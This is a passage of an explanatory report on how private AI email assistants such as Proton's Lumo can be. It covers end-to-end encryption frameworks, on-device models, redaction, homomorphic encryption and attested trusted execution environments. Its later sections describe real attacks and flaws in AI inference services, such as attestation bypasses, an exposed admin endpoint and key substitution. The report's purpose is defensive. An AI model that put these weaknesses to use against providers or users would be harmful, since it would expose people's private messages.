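2. **Whether the server works on plaintext.** It does. U2L encryption protects the email on its way to the model server, but this consideration is about what happens during processing. The paper's verdict is that plaintext inference is incompatible with E2EE because it exposes user data to a third party. Lumo fails here.
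3. **What kind of protection the processing has.** Lumo doesn't get this far. If Proton ran the model in a trusted execution environment it would, but Knodel and colleagues would still call the result incompatible, because they don't consider protection by hardware interchangeable with encryption.
4. **Whether users share a model trained on their messages.** Training one model on many people's encrypted mail would be incompatible with E2EE however the provider did it. Proton says it does not train on users' data, so Lumo has no problem here, but that can't reverse the result on plaintext.

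Ben has to set up the connector himself before the assistant can read any mail. He also has to pay for both Lumo Plus and Proton Mail, as Belfiore (2026) reports in *On a ouvert nos fichiers et nos mails à l’IA de Proton*. The connector is clearly off by default, so a mail service that began in Category 1 or 2 would drop to Category 3.

Ben's consent affects the category, but it does not make the processing compatible with E2EE. In their appendix, Knodel and colleagues consider first how a feature works, then what data goes into it, and last how much control the user has. If the provider can see the plaintext, they judge the feature incompatible before they consider user control.

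Even so, they prefer features that users authorise separately for each context, such as each chat. EconoTimes' *Proton Launches Lumo Desktop With Local File and Task Controls* (2026) describes a different kind of control, which lets users approve or block actions and give scheduled tasks their own permissions. Controls like these could stop Lumo from sending a reply without asking, but they would not by themselves let Ben share the dentist's mail with the model while keeping Anna's out.

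The paper's recommendation on processing leads to the same result. Providers should process protected content on the user's device where possible. If they use a server, no third party may be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the provider may use it only to fulfil that user's own requests. Stateless processing is necessary under this framework but isn't enough. If the model server deletes each request and Proton trains on none of them, Lumo satisfies the rule about use but still fails the rule about seeing.

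That makes the framework a coarse way to compare assistants. It classes Lumo as "incompatible" along with a chatbot whose owner logs every prompt and trains on it, although almost anyone would rather have Lumo read their mail. Green draws finer distinctions, calling Apple's trusted hardware "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" but much better than servers that employees can presumably log into. By that comparison, Lumo's model server is closer to an ordinary server, though data is better protected on its way there. Knodel and colleagues assess only whether a feature preserves E2EE, and they don't present their definitions as universal.

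### Why do link previews get an exception?

No popular messaging app would have E2EE if every disclosure to a third party broke it. For example, when Anna sends a link, the app may show the page's title and picture. Fetching them requires a third party to handle the link, which was part of her message. Strictly speaking, that violates E2EE confidentiality.

Knodel and colleagues accept this as a "caveat feature". Such a feature must make the app nicer to use, give third parties only strictly limited types or amounts of content, and already be common in the apps with the strongest encryption. An app stays in Category 2 only if users can turn such features off, as they can with link previews in Signal.

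They don't extend the exception to integrated assistants, because an assistant may process a great deal of content. Their appendix suggests another difference. A link generally points to information somewhere else, whereas a message contains the information. If Anna sends a link to a clinic's website and explains why she is going there, the preview discloses the web address, but a summary requires the explanation as well. (Some links are sensitive in themselves, such as one that opens a private document for anybody who has it.)

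Knodel and colleagues concede that "strictly limited" is ambiguous and decline to set a threshold, though they say that processing most of a user's content would be too much. Yet they put WhatsApp in Category 2, and their example of its departure from strict E2EE is a backup that the provider can read, which can contain years of messages. The only excuse for the backup seems to be that people are used to it, and in a few years they may be just as used to AI summaries. The amount of content disclosed is a better test than familiarity. A link preview passes that test, but Lumo's connector and the backup both fail it.

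### Mail that Proton has already handled

A messaging company can require everyone to use its app, so every message can start out encrypted, but a mail company has to accept email from anyone, including people who don't encrypt it. The dentist's email was already readable when it reached Proton, before Ben had connected any assistant. A framework built around messaging doesn't fit this case well.

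Taken literally, the categories put Proton Mail in Category 4 from the start. The first three all require at least one configuration in which no third party sees the main content, apart from small exceptions, and no setting lets Ben make his dentist's Gmail account encrypt. Proton would share a category with Telegram, where E2EE is off until a user turns it on for a particular chat, even though Proton turns it on by default between its own users. The rule about assistants dropping a service to Category 3 also stops making sense, because that would move Proton up a category.

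It is also unclear whether the dentist's email counts as protected content. Under the paper's definition, that depends on what the provider tells people, and Knodel and colleagues treat a general claim of E2EE as covering all the main content. Proton cites its "private email" as an example of full end-to-end encryption in its description of Lumo's security, which would include the dentist's message. But its mail policy says that software scans incoming mail before encrypting it. Whether the framework covers the email therefore depends on which Proton page one reads.

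The framework works better when applied to one message at a time, as its definition of a third party already is. The assistant makes a clear difference for Anna's email, because Proton could never read it before and now can for a few seconds. The dentist's email was already readable on Proton's server once, during the spam scan. Someone who accepts that scan has accepted that software on a Proton server may process the readable message in memory, and running a language model on it is the same sort of exposure.

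Proton could not have avoided the first exposure, because the email arrived in readable form and a server had to encrypt it. The assistant adds further exposures, possibly years later, with another for each follow-up question. If the email arrived in March and an intruder broke into Proton's servers in December, the intruder would find only ciphertext unless Ben asked Lumo about his dental appointments that day.

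Stored files are simpler. If Ben keeps his tax return in Proton's file storage, he is both the sender and the recipient, so he can't be overriding the wishes of a sender like Anna. Knodel and colleagues would still call plaintext inference on the file incompatible with E2EE, because Proton is neither the sender nor the recipient. But only Ben could object, and whether he has reason to do so depends on whether he knew that Proton could read the return while Lumo was working on it.

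## How much of the work can stay on the user's device?

Ben's laptop already has the dentist's email in readable form, so the laptop could also run the model that summarises it. No Proton server would handle the readable text, and Anna's messages would stay as private as they were before Ben had an assistant. Knodel and colleagues recommend this wherever possible. Whether it is possible depends on how good a model an ordinary laptop or phone can run.

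### Fitting a model onto a phone

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. Developers often round each parameter from 16 bits to about 4, which shrinks a 3-billion-parameter model from 6 GB to 1.5 GB. The device also needs some working memory for the text.

Rounding also makes the model faster, because the device generally has to read the whole model from memory to write each token, and phones do this slowly. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* gives reading speeds of 50 to 90 GB per second for phones and 2,000 to 3,000 for data-centre chips. A phone that reads 60 GB per second can read a 2 GB model 30 times a second, which limits it to about 30 tokens a second.

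Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) gives results from August for 41 compressed models, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. The timed task was to read 1,024 tokens, about as much as two ordinary emails, and write 256.

| Model | Parameters | Peak memory | Time | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 2.3 GB | 8.0 seconds | 63 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 4.0 GB | 21.4 seconds | 63 |
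| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 9 billion | 6.9 GB | More than 25 seconds | 61 |

The scores average five tests of tool use, following instructions, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. None involves summarising an email, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well a model would do that. The tests also let models reason at length before answering. When Artificial Analysis capped each answer at one minute of writing, LFM2.5-2.6B's score fell from 63 to 38. A short summary needs much less reasoning than a mathematics problem, however.

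### Assistants that already work this way

Google's Pixel 9 and 10 phones summarise notifications and proofread messages with Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone. *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) describes how Google made it faster. An added component predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. It keeps only those that match what it would have generated, so the output doesn't change. Some tasks ran at least 50% faster on a Pixel 9 than with Google's previous method.

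Careful prompting can also make an on-device model respond faster. Android Developers Blog (2026) describes an app that used a preview version of Gemini Nano to turn a travel itinerary into a short briefing. The developers cut the response time from 13 seconds to under 2 by rewriting their first prompt, which had made the model write far too much.

Apple has two language models for its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger model would not fit in a phone's working memory, so the device keeps it in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the request.

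In December 2025, Apple gave email preview summaries as an example of work done on the device, but warned that proofreading or editing an email might send it to Apple's servers. The September 2026 version of the same page no longer mentions email previews, and "when possible" has become "in many cases". The page therefore no longer assures readers that the summaries stay on the phone, though this doesn't show that Apple has moved them to a server. Users can export a report of the requests their device has sent to Apple's AI servers. One newer mail feature does run locally. When someone calls an airline, the iPhone can find the booking number in their email and display it during the call, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27*.

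Proton's drafting tool, Scribe, has a version that runs locally, though Proton warns that it may be slow if the computer is short of memory. iPhone users might not need to download a model, because other companies' apps can use Apple's on-device model, as confirmed by an answer in *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Apple also provides software for running models that developers supply.

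Many people's phones are too old to run an AI assistant locally. TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* lists the models from the iPhone 11 to the standard iPhone 15 as able to run iOS 27 but none of its AI features. A provider that supported only local processing would have to leave those customers out.

### Work that still needs a server

*As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a laptop can answer questions from a collection of documents. An Apple M1 laptop with 16 GB of memory found five relevant passages for each question and passed them to a model. The replies contained the right answer 56% of the time with a local model of 7 billion parameters, and 60% of the time with gpt-4o-mini, a cheap remote model that OpenAI released in 2024. The local model typically took 4.0 seconds and the remote one 0.9 seconds.

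The 4-point gap is encouraging, but it comes from 147 short factual questions, and the best server models of late 2026 are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini. The gap is probably much wider for harder requests. Battery life is less of a problem. A fully local answer used about 27 milliwatt-hours, so a typical 50 watt-hour laptop battery could power roughly 1,800 such answers.

Length is a bigger obstacle. Artificial Analysis limited its main results to 16,000 tokens per task because a window of 64,000 would not fit in a phone's memory. If Ben gets 60 emails a week at 500 tokens each, they total 30,000 tokens, which is over that limit. A local model could summarise the emails one at a time and then combine the summaries. At eight seconds per email, that takes eight minutes, which is too slow for a chat but fine for a scheduled summary that runs before Ben gets up.

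Small models are least reliable when they have to take actions. To search a mailbox or move a message, an assistant must write a command in an exact format. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a mobile word game, reports that small models asked for JSON, a common data format, may add stray formatting, stop halfway, or fill valid JSON with wrong values. The best small models scored about 77% on Artificial Analysis's tool-use test. Apple sends this kind of work, along with complex reasoning, to its most capable server model.

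A recent device can handle summaries, proofreading and simple questions about a few emails locally. Long conversations and tasks with many steps still work much better on a server.

### Searching the mailbox on the laptop

Even when a server has to write the answer, an app on Ben's laptop can select which messages to send. Proton Mail Bridge already decrypts his mailbox on the laptop, so the app could build a search index there.

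A keyword index records which words appear in which messages. It is quick to build and good at finding an exact invoice number, but a search for "dentist" would miss an email that only mentions a root canal. An index based on meaning can find that email. A small model turns each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages about similar things get similar lists. The laptop then converts Ben's question the same way and picks the messages whose embeddings are closest to it.

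Zerhoudi and colleagues measured both methods on the M1 laptop. The ranking score is 1 when the most relevant documents come first.

| Documents | Time to build the meaning index | Ranking score, by meaning | Ranking score, by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 seconds | 0.969 | 0.711 |
| 25,000 | 49 seconds | 0.955 | 0.653 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 minutes | 0.910 | 0.592 |

Searches by meaning took hundredths of a second. A cheaper laptop without a dedicated graphics chip got the same ranking scores but took nearly five times as long to index 10,000 documents. The test documents were public passages, and real mail is messier. With 10,000 documents in each collection, the meaning index scored 0.888 on Wikipedia passages but only 0.545 on financial ones. Combining the two methods helped slightly on scientific and medical texts but lowered the financial score to 0.512.

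In another test, the laptop did the search and a remote model wrote the answer. This took 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 4.4 seconds when the laptop did everything. A provider can therefore keep the search private without making the assistant slow.

The index itself needs protection. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the embedding model can sometimes reconstruct parts of a text from its embedding. If Proton stored Ben's index on a server in a form it could read, it would expose some of what the encrypted mailbox protects. The index should stay on the laptop or go to Proton only after the laptop has encrypted it.

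Local search works best for questions that a few messages can answer. If Ben asks what he missed this week, the assistant needs every message from the week. Picking the five best matches would give him a misleading summary. The laptop can still select messages by date and leave out newsletters. It could also leave out any message that arrived end-to-end encrypted, which would keep Anna's mail off the server.

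### Letting Ben choose the thread

Some users would rather choose what to share themselves. The *Feature Request* on Proton's forum suggested a forwarding address for Lumo instead of ongoing access to the mailbox. It also proposed a "Send to Lumo" button in Proton Mail, which would share one thread at a time, and a way to share chosen threads for a single session.

The button looks like the best of these for privacy. Ben's device has already decrypted the thread and could send it the same way it sends text he pastes in. A forwarding address would be riskier, because the mail might arrive when Ben has no chat open. Unless his own device collected it, a Proton server would have to keep the thread, and a key that opens it, until Lumo was ready. With session sharing, ending the session stops the app from sending the thread again but can't erase text the server has already read, so Ben still depends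 on Proton deleting it after use.

A button would work well with local search. The laptop could find five messages and show Ben the list, and he could remove Anna's before anything left the device. That would take one extra click, which is less work than copying each email by hand.

### Quoted replies, attachments and follow-up questions

Sending only one thread can still include a lot of unnecessary text, because most mail programs copy the earlier messages underneath each reply. In a thread of six messages with 100 new words in each, the last one contains all 600 words. Sending all six would send 2,100 words, because the first message appears six times, the second five times, and so on.

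An app could send each piece of new text once, or only the pieces relevant to the question, but it would sometimes need to keep quoted text. If someone copied Ben into the thread at the fourth message, the quoted text is his only record of the first three. Replies written between quoted lines also make no sense without those lines. Attachments are easier to leave out. The app could send only the file name unless Ben asks about the contents, and then extract the relevant page on his laptop.

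Follow-up questions multiply the amount of data the app sends. Suppose Ben's mailbox holds 20,000 messages of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Local search picks five messages, so his laptop sends 2,500 tokens of email, or 0.025% of the mailbox. He then has a ten-turn conversation, and each turn adds 300 tokens.

Lumo's server keeps nothing between requests, so the app resends the conversation each time. The first request contains 2,800 tokens, the second 3,100 and the tenth 5,500. Over the whole conversation the server processes

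10 × 2,500 + 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 25,000 + 300 × 55 = 41,500 tokens.

Only 5,500 of these 41,500 are distinct, so the server handles the same text about seven and a half times on average. The emails account for 25,000 of the total.

The app could instead drop the emails after the first turn and continue with only the questions and answers. The total would then be 2,500 + 16,500 = 19,000 tokens.

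| | Emails resent every turn | Emails dropped after the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens processed | 41,500 | 19,000 |
| Times the server decrypts each email | 10 | 1 |
| Tokens in the tenth request | 5,500 | 3,000 |

An intruder who captured only the tenth request would no longer get the original emails, though Lumo's answers might repeat parts of them. But the model no longer has the emails either. If the first summary left out the dentist's phone number and Ben asks for it at turn six, the app has to find that email again and resend it. Resending it once adds 500 tokens, bringing the total to 19,500, still less than half the original figure.

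### Replacing names and numbers

The laptop can also redact text before sending it. Software looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and replaces those it finds with placeholders such as PERSON_1. The same name always gets the same placeholder, so the model can still follow who did what. The laptop keeps the list of replacements and restores the original details in the answer.

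Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, measured how much personal data redaction misses. They combined fixed patterns with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, and ran them on 500 invented documents full of personal details. The tools caught every email address and phone number, because these follow a regular pattern, but missed 6% of postal addresses, 12% of people's names and 26% of organisations' names. They also missed most employee numbers until the researchers added a pattern for them. A mail app could catch more people's names by searching for every name in Ben's address book. All four redaction designs compared in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) include a rule for known names.

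Agyemang and colleagues cut the leak rate on these documents to 0.6%, counting partial matches, by combining redaction with two other steps. A small local model rewrote requests to remove identifying details, and a local classifier kept requests on the device if it judged them simple enough. The classifier kept 94% of the requests on the device, so most of the improvement came from not sending them. The researchers compared answer quality only for redaction, so it is unclear whether the local model would have answered those requests well.

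Redacting every name may still not hide who a text is about. A reader who sees neither name can still recognise a chief financial officer whose wife works for a competitor. In a test by Agyemang and colleagues on 20 such texts, a model judged the person or organisation to be identifiable in at least 95% of cases, even after redaction and rewriting.

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *RAT-Bench*. They wrote 100 profiles of invented people using US census data, generated texts about them and ran 12 combinations of tools and models on those texts. A language model then tried to identify each person. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or narrowed the person down to fewer than about five Americans.

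| Tool | Details written plainly | Details written unusually | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |

The researchers made the test deliberately hard by choosing people with unusual combinations of details. The ranking is still a problem for a mail app, because the two best tools in the table run on Microsoft's and OpenAI's servers, and using them would mean sending Ben's unredacted mail to another company first. Llama and Presidio can run on a laptop, but they let more people be identified. Presidio also did much worse in other languages. Its failure rate on plainly written details in that comparison was 48% for English texts and 88% for Spanish ones.

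Placeholders themselves reveal little, and most of the risk comes from what the software leaves in the text. In a test in *SurrogateShield* (2026), which proposes using realistic false details instead of placeholders, Claude recovered only 1.5% of the original values from text with placeholders.

Redaction can also make answers worse. Agyemang and colleagues had a small model answer 50 requests containing personal details, with and without redaction, and a model acting as judge preferred the unredacted version 78% of the time. A different judge preferred it in 75% of 20 cases. The researchers call the loss of quality modest. The preference is strong, but it doesn't show how much better the preferred answers were. *Redakto* (2026), which presents another redaction tool, found that redacted text remained useful across a variety of tasks. The loss probably depends on the request. A model can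 tell that an email is a complaint without knowing who sent it, but it may struggle to write a warm reply if the sender's name has been replaced with a placeholder such as PERSON_1.

For Lumo, redaction would mainly protect people other than Ben, since Proton knows from the login that the request is his. But Proton's mail servers record who wrote to him and when, so Proton might be able to match a redacted email to its sender. Redaction would be more useful against an intruder who reached the model server but not those records.

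### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes much of this trimming a legal duty. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing, a principle called data minimisation. Article 25 requires companies to build this principle into their products and make it the default. The regulation covers a Swiss company like Proton when it offers services to people in the EU. Using data counts as processing, so the server's work on an email is covered even if the company deletes the email after a few seconds.

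The purpose here is to answer Ben's request. If five messages are enough, it is hard to justify sending the whole inbox, or resending those five nine more times when later questions don't need them. The data must also be "adequate", and an assistant that gets too little text may give Ben the wrong appointment.

It is less clear whether the rule would require Proton to run the model on Ben's laptop. Under the regulation's preamble, companies should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and a recent laptop can summarise an email without a server. But Article 25 lets a company take cost and the state of the technology into account, and many customers have older devices or want better answers than a small model gives. A provider could reasonably defend using a server for difficult requests. It would have a much weaker case for sending thousands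 of messages there to find the five relevant ones, since a laptop can index them in a few minutes.

Replacing names would help a provider comply with the GDPR. But Krčo and colleagues explain that the regulation still applies to data without direct identifiers, which it treats as pseudonymous. Proton would therefore still have to justify processing each redacted email.

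## Can a server process text that its operator cannot read?

Redaction and local search reduce how much email reaches Proton's model server, but whoever controls that server can still read the rest. Two technologies could prevent this. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on text without decrypting it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the text, but inside an isolated part of the computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to inspect. FHE gives the stronger guarantee but is still far too slow for a chatbot. TEEs run at nearly normal speed, and several large companies already use them for AI.

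### Computing on encrypted text

In an FHE scheme, a server can add two ciphertexts to get a third that decrypts to the sum of the original numbers. It can multiply them in a similar way. A language model is largely a long series of additions and multiplications, so the server can run it on encrypted numbers from start to finish. Ben's laptop would encrypt the dentist's email, and the server would compute an encrypted summary. Only the laptop could decrypt the summary or any of the intermediate results.

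Knodel and colleagues consider processing messages under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) compatible with end-to-end encryption, provided the company doesn't train a shared model on the messages. A breach or a court order would yield only ciphertext, as with stored mail. Proton could still tell when Ben used the assistant and roughly how much text he sent. FHE alone also doesn't prove that the server ran the right model.

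Most of the slowdown comes from multiplication. Each ciphertext contains random noise that keeps it secure. The noise grows as the server computes, and it grows fastest when the server multiplies. The server has to refresh a ciphertext before the noise becomes too large for the number inside to be decrypted correctly, and refreshing is slow. Some steps in a language model use functions such as exponentials, which the server has to approximate with more multiplications.

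Ciphertexts also take up a lot of space. *Cachemir* (2026), which describes a system for generating text under FHE, packs 32,768 numbers into each one. At full size, such a ciphertext consists of two lists of 65,536 coefficients, with up to 1,763 bits each, so it occupies

2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits ≈ 29 MB.

As ordinary 16-bit numbers, the same contents would fit in 64 KB, about 440 times less.

### What FHE costs now

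In March 2025, Knodel and colleagues quoted an estimate from Zama, a company that develops fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), that running an average-sized language model under FHE cost about $5,000 per word. At that rate, a 100-word summary would have cost $500,000.

Researchers have improved on that enormously. THOR, a system from 2025, takes 1,652 seconds (about 27 minutes) to process 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B. Themis, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, is 4.51 times faster on the same hardware, a single Nvidia H100, so it takes just over six minutes. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, that comes to about 30 cents. Zama's estimate was for a different model, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable, but the newer one is no longer absurdly high.

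The waiting time is still an obstacle. The six minutes cover only one pass through the model, on an input about a quarter as long as a typical 500-token email, and the model needs another pass for each further token of its answer. If every pass took as long as the first, a 100-token summary would take ten hours. Later passes can be quicker if the server keeps its intermediate results, as ordinary chatbots do and as Cachemir does under encryption. *TurboFHE* (2026), a November paper, presents software that spreads the work over several graphics chips, but still describes FHE inference as "computationally intensive and memory demanding".

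FHE also has little benefit for a model this small. Ben's laptop can run an 8-billion-parameter model itself, and a phone ran a slightly larger one, though slowly, in Artificial Analysis' tests. Matthew Green raised this objection in 2025 on A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, writing that FHE worked only for tiny models that a weak device could run anyway. The models that can run under FHE have grown since then, but so have the models that fit on a phone. FHE will become useful to Proton once a server can use it to run a model that Ben's own devices can't.

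FHE's security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based encryption on 30 November 2026, after two weeks of rumours that an AI model had broken widely used cryptography. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper gives future quantum computers new ways to attack two lattice-based standards, but that these attacks pose no immediate threat and the other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems. FHE therefore seems no less safe than before.

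Another approach, multi-party computation, splits the data into shares held by several servers. To share the number 7, Ben's laptop could send a random number *r* to one server and 7 − *r* to another. Neither server can work out the 7 alone, but together they can compute with it by exchanging messages. *FESC* (2026) cites several such systems, including PUMA, which took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. If Proton ran all the servers, it could combine the shares and read the email. It would therefore need an independent partner, and Ben would have to trust the two companies not to collude.

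### Isolation and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the model work on plaintext while trying to prevent anyone else from reading it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that stays inside the chip and blocks access by other software on the machine, including the operating system and the administrators' tools. Knodel and colleagues compare it to a lockbox, where a program and its input go in and only the output comes out. A chatbot also needs a graphics chip inside the protected area, which Nvidia's confidential computing mode makes possible.

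Speed is not a serious problem. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran a chatbot inside a protected H100 GPU and found that the added delay was negligible for a 32-billion-parameter model. Their system also sets up a temporary key for each session, which Lumo's static key does not allow.

Isolation helps Ben only if his laptop can verify that the server has it, which remote attestation makes possible. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware puts the hash in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Ben's laptop checks the signature before it sends any text. According to Cohere, an AI company that sells this kind of service to businesses, the evidence shows whether the hardware is genuine, whether debugging is off and whether the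 expected code is running.

But a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the code does, so the operator publishes the fingerprint of every release in a transparency log, a public record that it can add to but not rewrite. The laptop refuses to use a server whose fingerprint is missing from the log. If Proton made a version that secretly copied Ben's messages, it would have to list that version where researchers could see it and ask what it was for. To find out, they would need the source code, and would have to compile it themselves and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint.

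The encrypted connection must also end inside the TEE. Otherwise Proton could send Ben's laptop a genuine report from one machine and receive his text on another. The TEE therefore creates its own pair of keys and includes the public one in the signed report, so the laptop can encrypt to that key. Lumo's app, by contrast, has to accept whatever key Proton's servers supply.

### The checks 1Password's app makes

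The password manager 1Password publishes a detailed account of how its apps do this. It uses TEEs, which it calls enclaves, on Amazon's servers for features that can't run entirely on a customer's device. The enclaves handle passwords and other secrets, but the same checks would work for a chatbot.

Before deploying a new version, 1Password signs it and records its hash in Rekor, a transparency log run by the Linux Foundation. A customer's app takes the following steps when it connects to an enclave.

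1. The app gets an attestation document and checks that Amazon's hardware system signed it. An ordinary server posing as an enclave would fail here.
2. It checks that 1Password signed the release, so an intruder can't run a different program in a genuine Amazon enclave.
3. It checks that the release is in Rekor. A secret version for one customer would fail unless 1Password had put it on the public record.
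4. It compares the fingerprints in the attestation document with those in the signed release. This catches a server that presents the papers for one program while running another.
5. It opens an encrypted connection and checks that the key at the other end matches the one in the attestation document.

If any check fails, the app does not communicate with the enclave. The root certificates for the first three checks are built into the app, so an attacker on the network can't replace them.

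1Password also restricts what the code inside can do with decrypted data. The enclave has no network connection of its own and no permanent storage by default. Outgoing traffic must pass through a proxy on the host machine, which accepts only a fixed list of destinations. The code encrypts data before saving it in a database, using keys that Amazon's key service releases only to an enclave with the right fingerprint.

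Log files are another risk, because staff read them to find faults. Programmers often log a whole request while fixing a bug, and could easily include a password by accident. 1Password writes its enclave programs in Rust and requires every type of data that is logged to have a version that is safe to record. If a programmer tries to log a type without one, the program won't compile. This stops careless mistakes, but a malicious programmer could define a "safe" version that includes the password.

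1Password reports that an independent audit in September 2024 found no major vulnerabilities. But it goes too far in saying that anyone can audit what it has deployed, because the log contains only hashes. Outsiders can use these to check that 1Password isn't secretly giving one customer a different release, but not whether the release everyone gets does what 1Password claims.

For Lumo, a similar system would let Ben verify part of Proton's promise not to keep his email. His laptop could confirm which program was handling the text, and researchers with the source code could confirm that the program didn't save it. He would still have to trust the chip maker and whoever wrote the app on his laptop. The app could be written to skip the checks, and this risk is greatest with web apps.

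The small company sol pbc, which makes a journal app, deals with this by building the accepted values into its open-source releases. jer and extro (2026) explain in *confidential processing* that the company can't change which servers the app accepts without visibly giving everyone a new version. If a check fails, the app sends nothing rather than falling back on a less secure server. The company offers the service only to people whose computers can't run its small model locally.

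### Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Confer

Four better-known systems use the same approach for AI. Apple's devices send requests they can't handle themselves to Private Cloud Compute. Meta built Private Processing for WhatsApp features such as message summaries. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on protected servers. The fourth is Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal. It was still running in late November 2026, when *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) described it.

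These systems differ in who vouches for the hardware. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEEs are attractive because they separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. WhatsApp has this separation, since Meta runs the servers and AMD and Nvidia make the protected hardware. So does Confer, which relies on AMD or Intel. Apple designs its own chips, writes the software and runs the data centres, so its customers have to trust one company for everything. Knodel and colleagues note that Apple takes unusual precautions, such as X-raying machines during assembly to look for tampering. Google also uses its own AI chips.

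Apple is more open about its software. It publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute for researchers to examine, though Green regrets that it doesn't publish all the source code. The user's phone determines whether a server is acceptable, which *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* calls the most important part of the design. Meta also lets researchers examine its server software, but they can't yet fully reproduce it from source. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to release all its serving code so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. Is It Really FOSS? found no public server code for Lumo.

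A provider might also single out one person, perhaps under a court order. A transparency log makes it hard to send that person's requests to a special version of the software. Apple also sends each connection to a randomly chosen server, so an intruder who has broken into one machine can't wait there for a particular person's requests. Proton describes neither protection for Lumo.

The outside reviews show how much users must trust the operator. NCC Group, a security firm, audited Google's system and concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing user data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. Zero-access encryption, by contrast, is meant to protect stored mail even if the provider as a whole wants to read it.

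Marlinspike announced in March 2026 that Confer's technology would also underpin Meta AI, according to *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*. Meta has since announced Side Chat, which will let WhatsApp users privately ask its assistant about an ongoing conversation. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Side Chat as another use of Private Processing. Side Chat would raise the same difficulty as Lumo's mail connector, because the conversation includes messages from people who did not ask for the assistant.

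### Flaws in WhatsApp's attestation

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) is the most informative public review. The security firm examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 issues. Eight were high severity, and some would have let a server pass attestation while an attacker read people's messages.

| Flaw | How an attacker could have used it | Meta's fix |
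|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the fingerprint | Add a setting that loads malicious code, which could copy every message | The server rejects dangerous settings |
| The fingerprint left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system | Invent a device that can read protected memory | A new startup program verifies the tables |
| The app believed what the chip's firmware reported about its own security updates | Run old firmware with known holes and lie about its version | The app checks a certificate signed by AMD |
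| Nothing in the attestation report showed that it was new | Break into one TEE once, then reuse its report and keys on a fake server | Each report includes a random value from the current connection |

The first two flaws show that a fingerprint covers only what the hardware measures. Anything the server loads afterwards can change the program's behaviour without changing the fingerprint. The last flaw could have let an attacker who broke in once keep running a fake server permanently, from anywhere in the world.

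Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults came from how Meta built the system, not from the idea of TEEs, but expected other companies to make the same mistakes.

### Problems at smaller providers

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes several failures at small companies that sell AI run in trusted execution environments (TEEs). The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, then cut off three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker also had to get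 in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE.

Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's TEE. The company used an open-source program called SGLang to run its models and had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. Only NEAR AI's proxy kept outsiders away from those functions, and the attacker used a bug in the proxy to reach one of them and execute the code. The hardware isolated the program correctly, but the program was unsafe. Volunteers at another company, teemoon, had pointed out the missing password in August but had not found the other flaws that made the attack possible.

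Venice's app encrypted each question to a key from a TEE, but sent the key for encrypting the answer outside the protected part of the message. Venice's server rewrote the field containing that key on every request, so anyone who controlled the server could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews from March onwards, including one by Miller, missed this. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, had found a different weakness in August. The first server in Venice's chain, which Phala ran, assembled its program each time it started, so the attestation did not record the exact code.

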